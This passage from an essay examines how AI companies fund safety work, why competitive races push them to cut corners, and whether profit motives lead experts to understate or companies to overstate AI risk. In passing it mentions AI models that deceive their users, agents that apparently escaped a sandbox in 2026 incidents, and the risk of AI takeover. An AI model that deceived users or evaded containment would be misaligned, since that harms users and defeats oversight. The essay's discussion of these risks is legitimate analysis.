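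Safety also appears to make up a small share of published AI research. In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors wrote in *Science* that an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were on safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated about 2% for 2017 to 2022. These estimates are old, depend heavily on what counts as safety, and exclude work that companies don't publish. Still, the definition would have to be very broad to raise the share from 2% to a third.

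### Why a worried company might still spend too little

Suppose a company could spend $50 million on a project that would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $20 billion of damage, but the company would bear only $2 billion of it, in lawsuits and lost business. The project's expected benefit to society is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is four times its cost. The company would receive only $20 million of that benefit (1% of $2 billion), so it would expect to lose $30 million by going ahead.

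Economists call the remaining $18 billion of damage an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Factory smoke is the textbook case. Even a well-meaning, informed owner who lives downwind may pollute, because the owner would pay for a cleaner chimney and the neighbours would get most of the benefit.

Safety findings also help competitors. If one company pays to learn how to detect when a model is deceiving its users, and publishes the method, every rival can use it for almost nothing. The company can keep the method secret, but then the other companies' models stay dangerous and several teams may pay to discover the same thing.

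Careful testing also takes time, which a rival may use to release a better model. Constantin reports that when OpenAI halted some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but OpenAI's managers must have noticed that their rival was still working.

Investors add to the pressure. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they need steadily better models to justify those valuations.

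Competition can push companies to rush even when the people running them would rather be careful. Suppose two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, share a market worth $20 billion in profit. If both rush or both take time over safety, each gets $10 billion. If only one rushes its model out, it gets $14 billion and the careful one gets $6 billion.

Each company that rushes adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident. An accident would cost each company $20 billion, whoever caused it, because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. So for each company that rushes, both lose an expected $2 billion apiece. The table gives the expected profits in billions of dollars.

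| | Birch is careful | Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 4, Birch 12 |
| **Alder rushes** | Alder 12, Birch 4 | Alder 6, Birch 6 |

If Birch is careful, Alder makes 12 by rushing and 10 by being careful. If Birch rushes, Alder makes 6 by rushing and 4 by being careful. Alder does better by rushing either way, and so does Birch. They both rush and make 6 each, though they would have made 10 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

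The table leaves out losses to people outside the two companies. If the accident would also cost those people $200 billion, their expected loss when both companies rush is $40 billion, twice the profit of the whole market.

Alder's staff may understand this but be unable to do much about it. If they persuade Alder to be careful while Birch rushes, the company loses $2 billion and the chance of an accident falls only from 20% to 10%. They would do better to ask someone with power over both companies to step in. The frontier company employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 took a similar approach when they appealed to the US government. The signers included some of the most senior executives, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*.

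Anthropic has told investors something similar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share-offering documents as saying that it won't slow down on its own and will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI.

A company that says it would slow down if its competitors did may be sincere, or it may be making an excuse. Either way it will keep going, so we can't tell which from its statements alone.

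Real races also differ from the example because companies deal with each other for years, so one that cuts corners can expect its rivals to retaliate. But in a 2016 mathematical model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that a race could become more dangerous when the teams knew more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to skimp on safety to catch up.

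### When caution pays

OpenAI's pause in August doesn't fit the example well, because OpenAI stopped some of its training while a major rival continued. OpenAI also said it wouldn't charge customers for the new monitoring. Companies evidently have some reasons to spend on safety, and changing the numbers in the example shows how strong those reasons need to be.

Greater liability could remove the incentive to rush. Rushing gains a company $4 billion of its rival's business and costs it 10% of whatever it would lose in an accident. If courts made companies pay for more of the damage, raising that loss from $20 billion to more than $40 billion, rushing would no longer pay, whatever the other company did. Mills reports that some people who expect a safe future for AI cite this threat of liability.

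Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so its owners lose no more than they would from $1 trillion of damage. Liability also requires tracing the harm to a particular company, and it can't apply to human extinction because no one would be left to sue.

Customers can have the same effect as courts. A bank choosing an AI agent to handle its payments, for example, will want evidence that the agent won't take money from the wrong account. If customers distrusted a rushed product so much that rushing won a company only $1 billion of business from its careful rival, the company would gain less than its expected loss of $2 billion, so both companies would be careful.

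Customers pay mostly for their own safety. Car buyers have long cared more about airbags than about whether the bonnet is soft enough for a pedestrian to survive hitting it. Similarly, an AI company that listens to its customers will work harder to prevent errors that annoy them than to stop a stranger from using the model to attack a hospital.

Some safety work also pays for itself by improving the product, as training on human feedback did for ChatGPT. Companies have a financial reason to do this work, so their spending on it is little evidence of whether they would fund safety work that doesn't pay for itself.

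Concern for reputation can make a whole industry more cautious, because the public often doesn't distinguish between companies. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American electricity companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, since another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. AI companies may have started to think this way. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. This followed the attack on Hugging Face, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had felt "very viscerally". If the companies share their findings, they also partly solve the problem of paying for research that helps a rival.

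A company can also limit its own pursuit of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. This structure lets managers put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to, because almost any safety budget could count as a balance. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

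All these pressures are strongest when harm is frequent, visible and easy to trace to the company responsible, and weakest when a disaster has never happened or when damage is spread thinly over people who don't know which model caused it. Philanthropists and governments that want to pay for work companies would otherwise neglect should probably start with research on those last two kinds of harm.

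### Promises of a fifth and a third

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led a new team to do this work.

Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Days later, citing people familiar with the team's work, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute and had never given it anything close to 20%.

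That August, Altman said that OpenAI was still committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety "across the entire company". This promise is much easier to keep than the original, though it sounds the same, because it could include the routine testing and monitoring of products. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an account that would let outsiders check either version. The original four-year pledge runs until July 2027, but the team it was meant to supply lasted less than a year.

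The original promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and AI companies have been buying compute rapidly. If a company's supply grows tenfold, a fifth of the old supply is 2% of the new one.

Bengio and his co-authors asked for more in their 2024 article. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No frontier company is known to have adopted the target. Anthropic's 6% would have to rise more than fivefold to reach it, although one figure is a share of compute and the other a share of a budget. The third was a judgement about priorities and not the result of a calculation. (Economists have since tried to calculate what the risk would justify, and Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that the world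 spends far too little.)

In a later proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ptd calls on companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once their models score 205 on the ECI, an index of capability. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, so the commitment would not apply yet. The figure of a quarter is based on nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of the construction cost. The analogy is imperfect because nuclear safety spending is easier to enforce. A regulator would refuse a power company a licence if it didn't pay for thick concrete, and an inspector can check that the concrete is there.

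An inspector can't easily tell whether a piece of AI research is about safety. As Gan notes, genuine safety research can also make models more capable. A company required to spend a third of its budget on safety would be tempted to relabel work it was already doing. Even honest companies could disagree about which work counts as safety research.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting capabilities research instead. Companies would log every job that runs on their chips and publish how much compute goes to each kind of work. In their illustration, capabilities research drops from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers get 51%. They admit that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but argue that further checks could bring the error as low as about 6%. That would be accurate enough to catch a company that claimed 20% and really used 40%, but much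 less useful for checking whether a company's safety share was 6% or 10%.

If a company increases the share of its compute spent on safety, it has to take that compute from something else. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Taking it from customers makes their service worse but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before stronger models arrive, but everyone waits longer for the benefits and lives longer with the risks of each model along the way.

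In Gan's model, a company that needs to free up compute loses less by taking it from capabilities research than from customers once that research uses more than about 64% of its compute. Anthropic's share is 73%, which suggests that it should slow its research before it rations its customers. But free users and internal use could account for the difference, and the threshold depends heavily on assumptions about how much customers value extra compute.

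### Who sets the agenda

Funders influence which questions researchers study, even when they don't influence the findings. Whether money also changes what experts say about the risks is a separate dispute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose priorities include off-switches, speed limits and liability laws. Macroscopic's concerns are misuse, the welfare of AI systems and whether those systems will cooperate with one another. A researcher with a good idea about off-switches would therefore probably apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

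Governments do the same. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. This moved public money away from subjects important to ethics researchers.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* traced only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, which attracts 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. Companies do a lot of this research, which probably explains much of the gap. If so, we can learn little from counting grants in a field where companies do much of the work.

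In O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues' *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists rated 105 technical areas of safety research to help funders choose between them, with each specialist rating only the areas they knew. They scored from 1 to 5 how much solving an area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses), and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The researchers multiplied the two average scores to get the area's "promise", which has a maximum of 25.

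The top area, with a score of 21.25, was predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow. Six of the top ten areas were tests for dangerous abilities, including deception and helping with biological or chemical weapons. Monitoring AI agents ranked fourth, more than a year before the incidents of 2026 made it an obvious priority.

The exact order means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area and four rated whether money would help. Monitoring had nine ratings on each question, so its high score is more reliable. The researchers also recruited mainly people who had published in the listed areas, and about one in ten of those invited took part. Specialists may naturally think that their own subject is important and that $10 million would help it. All but one of the 53 participants rated at least one area highly on both questions.

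Scoring areas by what $10 million could achieve in two years favoured work that fits into a small, short grant. Eight areas scored high for importance but low on this measure, including securing the hardware that models run on and understanding in detail how models reason. A foundation that gives two-year grants will find good reasons to pay for more tests, and can do so for a decade without ever paying for secure hardware. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger security programmes lasting two to five years.

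In a February 2026 survey before a private summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers from the safety field said whether their community should put more or less effort into various problems. Forty-three wanted more work on the danger that a group of people will use AI to seize power. On average, respondents wanted slightly less work on the danger that AI systems themselves will take over, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more.

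Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15% of respondents. Someone could consider technical research the most important kind of work and still want additional money to go elsewhere, because they believe it already gets most of the funding.

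These 59 people are atypical even among people who worry about AI. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already thought alike and had recommended essays on AI-assisted seizures of power before asking about such seizures. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. The question was also ambiguous, since some respondents may have imagined a bigger budget and others a fixed one, in which more money for one problem means less for another.

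The two surveys could lead a foundation to spend the same $10 million in very different ways, but they don't really contradict each other. O'Brien and colleagues left policy and advocacy off their list, so their experts couldn't vote for either.

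## Do profit motives lead experts to play down the risks?

Profit motives probably make some experts less willing to see or admit the risks of AI, but there is little evidence that this happens on a large scale. Company researchers are more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. Yet in 2026 some of the loudest warnings came from people whose pay depended on frontier companies. Money may influence what experts think should be done about the danger more than how large they say it is.

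A conflict of interest is a financial or career stake that could sway a person's judgement, whether or not it does. Nearly every AI expert has one, so we learn little by pointing it out. It is more useful to ask how money could change what experts say, and what we would expect to see if it did.

### Five ways money could matter

Most simply, experts may keep quiet to protect their income. Frontier companies pay staff partly in shares that become theirs to keep only after a set period, so a researcher who convinced the public that a model was dangerous might lose a lot of money. Experts may also keep quiet to protect their careers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes videos in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who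 urge caution. A safety non-profit collected the videos, so the speakers were probably more worried than their colleagues.

Other people may sincerely believe what suits them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that for years he minimised his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He was a university professor at the time, and although he also co-founded a company, the motive he describes is love of the work. Academics can therefore be biased in the same direction as company staff, and comparing the two groups would not reveal any bias they share.

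AI companies may also attract people who were never worried. Suppose 40 out of 100 machine learning graduates fear a catastrophe. If 10% of the worried graduates and 30% of the others join AI companies, the companies hire four worried people and 18 unworried ones. Worried people then make up 18% of the recruits, compared with 40% of the graduates, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

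This selection can also work the other way. Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), a Chinese account of eight interviews in New York Magazine, reports that people who later left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had known about the danger when they joined, and that some had joined because of it.

The last two possibilities concern what the public gets to hear. A company can stop its staff from publishing or speaking, and it can influence university researchers through grants, computing power and the prospect of a job.

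| Mechanism | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing pay or equity | People express more worry in private or anonymously than under their own names |
| Motivated reasoning | The same people become less worried after joining a company, even in anonymous answers |
| Selection | New recruits are already less worried than people who chose other jobs |
| Limits on publication and speech | Contracts punish criticism, or companies hold back worrying results |
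| Influence on universities | Researchers with company money reach milder conclusions than others studying the same question |

An anonymous survey that compares employers can't separate motivated reasoning from selection, because both would make company staff look less worried. It also wouldn't reveal whether people hide their fears in public, since they could answer truthfully when anonymous. The best evidence would come from asking the same people about the risks before they joined a company, while they worked there and after they left.

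### What company researchers say in surveys

In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much. This is the clearest sign that an expert's employer matters, but any of the first three mechanisms could explain it. Company researchers might also be right about the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that similar shares of researchers in every sector thought most people don't understand the potential risks.

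A better test of financial bias is a question where the employer has money at stake. AI companies train models on other people's writing and pictures, and would face large costs if they needed permission for all of it. Yet 43% of company researchers said that companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics, and the difference was not statistically significant. If company researchers tended to adopt opinions that suit their employer, the gap should have been larger.

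Company researchers were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry about AI (7% against 4%), although hype helps companies attract customers and investors. They named job losses slightly more often too (9% against 7%). Of these worries, only environmental damage fits the idea that profit motives lead experts to play down risks. About 2% of researchers in universities and research organisations named it as their greatest worry, and almost nobody in companies did.

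Respondents' answers differed more by their beliefs about AI than by their employer. Among those who didn't think AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did. The gap between employers was only three points. People who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%).

The results of Field's smaller survey are mixed. On average, industry respondents agreed more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 out of 5, against 3.27), and they were more inclined to see future AIs as tools without goals (3.50 against 3.09). But they disagreed more firmly that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). Even the safety researchers gave that statement a higher score than industry respondents did, at 2.14.

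Someone who builds software may doubt that AI will kill everyone and still value the people who stop it from failing. That would explain the pattern, but with so few industry respondents, the pattern may not be real. Only about 16% of the 111 respondents, or 18 people, worked in industry, and perhaps only 14 of them answered these questions, since the industry averages are all multiples of one-fourteenth. If four of them had chosen an answer one step lower on the question about overstated risks, the gap with academics would have almost disappeared.

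Both surveys also group frontier companies with all other industry employers. A researcher who detects card fraud for a bank has little financial interest in whether people fear superintelligence. And the answers predate the events of 2026.

### What staff may say and publish

The best-documented limit on speech became public in May 2024. Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released former staff from the agreements.

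Huxiu's account of the 2026 interviews says that departing staff may have to promise not to disparage the company to keep their vested equity. Such an agreement is especially misleading because it can also forbid them to mention that it exists. The public hears no criticism from former staff and may conclude that they have none.

People can censor themselves even when no contract requires it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Present harms can be just as awkward for an employer as future ones. In 2020, Google asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw the "stochastic parrots" paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She left in the dispute that followed, and she and Google still disagree about whether she resigned or was fired.

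By September 2026, staff at frontier companies were talking openly about extinction. When Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic over the risk, important staff who still worked there publicly agreed with him. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) says this agreement set his resignation apart from earlier ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). His colleague Anna Wang wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers.

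These companies evidently let staff say that AI could kill everyone. They may be much stricter about letting staff disclose details, such as how a particular model failed a test. Someone deciding which research to fund would learn more from those details than from another estimate of the chance of extinction.

There may still be a gap between what senior people say in public and in private. Zeteo quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear when he talks to them. This kind of evidence would reveal the first mechanism in the table, but it is one person's account of private conversations. People may also choose milder words in public to avoid causing panic.

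### Company money in universities

Most respondents to the UCL survey thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. One was most worried about the cost of computing, because only rich organisations can afford the chips and everyone else gets left out of research. Another worried that the most advanced research no longer happens in universities.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson similarly argued in *Science* in 2023 that companies increasingly dominate the computing power, data and skilled people that modern AI research depends on, and that this gives them growing influence over the direction of the field. A university can't easily study how a frontier model learns if it can't afford to train one. It can study a finished model, but often only through the access the company allows.

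In a 2021 paper, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer scientists at leading universities and found that support from large technology companies was common. They compared this support to the tobacco industry's funding of health research, which helped cigarette makers look responsible and cast doubt on the evidence against them.

The comparison with tobacco shows how company funding could corrupt AI research, but academics can receive that funding without being corrupted by it. The money may have changed only which questions they study. If a company funds ten studies on making models more accurate and none on how the models affect the workers they replace, all ten may still be excellent and honest. The UCL respondents were complaining about such priorities in funding. Some may also have been frustrated that their own subject wasn't funded.

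Company influence doesn't always draw attention away from safety. Nvidia's gift of computing capacity, for example, is meant for safety research. Researchers could test whether company money makes academics play down the risks by collecting papers on one narrow question, such as how often safeguards fail, and having readers rate each paper's conclusions without knowing who funded it. Researchers would also need to compare each academic's writing before and after the funding, because companies may choose to fund people who already agree with them.

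### Lessons from medicine

Medical researchers have done something similar for drugs, sorting clinical trials by who paid for them and comparing the results. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. They found that trials sponsored by the manufacturer had favourable results and conclusions more often than trials with other funding. The usual checks on the quality of a trial's methods did not explain the difference. This tendency of sponsored studies to favour their sponsors is called the funding effect.

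The effect can occur without anyone inventing data. A company can compare its drug with too small a dose of a rival's, choose to measure whatever the drug is most likely to improve, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. If a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, then on average one will. If the company publishes only that trial, the journal article may be entirely accurate, but doctors will still think the drug works.

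A frontier company that tests its own model is in much the same position. It chooses the tests, how hard to try to provoke bad behaviour, and how much to publish, and it also wants to sell the model. Its report that the model is safe is therefore useful evidence that needs an independent check, much like a manufacturer's trial.

Companies do publish some unwelcome results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model at the end of September 2026 after it failed the company's own safety tests. A drug company that abandoned a drug after a bad trial would deserve credit too, but doctors would still want to know about the trials of the drugs it did sell. Many countries therefore now expect companies to register a trial publicly before it starts, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear.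 AI companies could register their planned safety tests in the same way.

The analogy is much weaker for experts' opinions about extinction. The medical studies compared trials that measured outcomes in patients, whereas an expert who puts the risk at 1% or 20% hasn't run a trial. A drug company also clearly wants a trial to favor its drug, but it is less obvious what an AI company wants people to believe about extinction, since some critics think that frightening claims help to sell the product. So we can't use the size of the medical effect to decide how much to adjust an AI researcher's forecast.

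### People who spoke against their interests

If experts mostly said whatever made them money, few would give up money to warn the public. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Coxon told her that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

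Coxon's decision to give up the equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he hadn't cut all his financial ties to the industry. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was afraid that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His account is therefore good evidence of the pressure and fear inside the companies, but not of a particular failure at Anthropic.

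David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, is a better witness to how a company handles risk day to day. He worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable.

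Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning are meant to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, and blamed the rush from one launch to the next. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage (Constantin reports both sides).

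Robinson may have kept valuable equity after more than three years, so his departure is weaker evidence of financial sacrifice than Coxon's. But he also changed his mind in a direction that a profit motive would not explain. The journalist Josh Marshall, who is sceptical of both AI's boosters and its doomsayers, writes in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) that Robinson joined in 2023 with much the same outlook. By the time he left, he could no longer rule out the arguments for catastrophic risk.

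Robinson may have been persuaded by what he saw or by the people around him. Marshall suspects that Robinson's colleagues influenced him a little, since it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. If people at frontier companies assume that AI could be catastrophic, working there might make someone more worried, which is the opposite of the effect profit motives are supposed to have. One person's experience isn't enough to show this, but it is another reason to survey the same people before and after they join.

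The July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, involved far more people but a much smaller sacrifice. Its 1,171 signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for ways to slow all frontier AI development, but did not promise to slow down themselves. Developing ways to slow down costs a company much less than slowing down, and a slowdown that applied to every company would not put the signatories' own employers at a disadvantage.

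*Pacing the Frontier* is therefore good evidence that many people at these companies, including some of the best paid, are willing to acknowledge the risk, but it doesn't show what they would give up to reduce it. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote in September that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so when Anthropic sells shares to the public. The question is a little unfair, because one employee giving up his shares would barely change humanity's chances.

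None of this fits the idea that company experts deny the danger because the company pays them. But money could still influence how they go from accepting the danger to deciding to push ahead. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon said Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible AI company. Coxon also told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps people justify pushing ahead.

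Someone who thinks this way can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still conclude that their company must keep building AI, because a rival would be worse. That conclusion suits shareholders as well as denying the risk would. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that AI companies exaggerate the extent to which the race is purely a coordination problem, and that a company doing something very dangerous should just slow down.

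The companies' argument may still be correct. As the example of Alder and Birch showed, a company that slows down alone can lose business without making the world much safer. But the argument depends on how reckless the rivals are and how much one company's restraint would achieve, and staff have an obvious interest in being pessimistic about both. Bias can therefore affect these judgments as well as experts' estimates of the risk.

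### Should worried staff leave?

On 8 October 2026, Bengio published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He asked those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety teams there are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that an American company must build the systems these companies are racing to build before China or a less moral rival does, because he thinks no country or company is ready to do so safely.

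Bengio also has something to gain, although his organization has no shareholders to enrich. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that it needs time and people. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio is open about his stake in its success, so readers can take it into account.

Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, mainly that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. Researchers need access to an unreleased model to test whether it deceives its users. Safety staff may also be able to stop a bad launch, which nobody at a university can do.

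Departures would also change the companies. If a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them seriously worried, and 200 of the worried ones leave without being replaced, the worried share falls from 30% to 12.5%. Managers will hear fewer objections, and a later survey will find less worry among the company's experts even though none of them has become less worried.

On the other hand, staying achieves little if managers don't act on what safety staff tell them. According to Huxiu, former employees say leaders listened carefully and promised changes but didn't make them. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that shaping the technology's direction was getting harder by the time she left in 2024. But people who felt they had influence would have been less likely to leave, so former employees probably give a gloomier picture than those who stayed.

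Bengio's case is therefore strongest for people who make models more capable and for safety researchers who could do the same work elsewhere. It is weakest for people who need access to unreleased models or have a real say in whether to release them. They could test their influence by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as a launch that goes ahead despite their written objection. Otherwise they may keep finding reasons to stay, as Bengio once found reasons not to worry.

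### Why a motive does not make a claim false

Yann LeCun dismisses the fear that AI could cause human extinction, and his company, AMI Labs, stands to gain if he is right that language models are a dead end. That interest doesn't make his opinion worthless or prove that the opposite is true.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and then hears an expert say that it doesn't. She believes that an expert with nothing at stake would say this 90% of the time if there were no serious risk, and 30% of the time if there were, because experts make mistakes. Her estimate should fall to about 8%. If she then learns that this expert's income depends on his answer, and that he would have said the same thing whatever the truth, her estimate should return to 20%, because his statement is no longer evidence either way. It should go no higher, because his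 motive is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

LeCun is almost certainly not the expert in this example, because his opinions have not simply followed his income. In 2024, while he worked for Meta and it was spending heavily on language models, he was already saying that these models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He probably started a company to build an alternative because he held this opinion, rather than adopting the opinion to help the company.

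His stake in AMI Labs doesn't clearly explain his views on extinction either. He says the systems he proposes will be safer than language models, and a company selling them might do better if customers feared its rivals' products. His job at Meta is a better reason for suspicion, because dismissing fears of extinction suited the company.

LeCun also gives arguments, which people can check without trusting him. For example, who owns AMI Labs doesn't affect whether a language model can plan or whether a better sandbox would have stopped OpenAI's agents. But his conflict of interest is a reason to look for what he leaves out, since an expert can mislead people while saying only true things.

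## Do profit motives lead companies to exaggerate the risks?

AI companies can gain from making people afraid of AI, but there is little evidence that they invent or exaggerate the danger for profit. Some of their leaders expressed the same fears before they had any AI products to sell. Self-interest is more evident in the remedies they propose, because even a company that sincerely fears AI will tend to prefer the rules that cost it least. Safety organisations also have their own interests, and some of their largest donors have owned shares in frontier companies.

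### Advertising, distraction and capture

Critics make three accusations. One is that warnings about AI's risks advertise the product. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He accepts that the risks may be real but thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

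Another complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI companies are already doing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes both this complaint and the one about advertising. So does Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), which suggests that people may come to see the warnings as "just masking everyday harms" such as copyright theft.

The third accusation is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the established companies they were meant to restrain. Timnit Gebru said "What is actually happening is regulatory capture" in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), and accused the companies' leaders of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Others think the aim is to keep competitors out. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says talk of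 slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". The complaint also comes from the libertarian right, where Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI "more consolidated".

Serazio's own research counts against the idea that companies deliberately use the threat of extinction to sell their products. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. If companies thought warnings of extinction sold software, they would presumably include some in their advertisements. The warnings might still impress investors, who care more than customers do about how powerful AI will become. Researchers could check this by comparing the share prices of listed AI companies just before and after prominent warnings.

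Warnings of catastrophe don't seem to have worked very well as a distraction either. In September 2025, after years of such public warnings, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. Headlines about extinction also didn't consistently distract readers in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, though legislators may be easier to distract.

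### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders had these fears long before they ran AI companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first point, Alexander cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey. Most of the respondents were academics, and over half of all respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. He could have strengthened this argument with the surveys by Field and the UCL team. If staff exaggerated to help their employers, they should sound more worried than academics, but people in industry as a whole sounded somewhat less worried in those surveys.

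Alexander's examples of independent experts are less convincing. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked for Google for ten years, as Alexander's own account of Hinton's resignation implies. Several of his other examples are former staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. These former employees do show that people can stay worried after leaving, when exaggeration no longer helps their employer.

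Even if everyone is equally worried about AI risks, companies can still use that worry strategically. A locksmith may share the police's beliefs about burglary but mention it only when he is selling locks. Similarly, surveys can show that companies aren't lying about the risks, but not why they bring them up.

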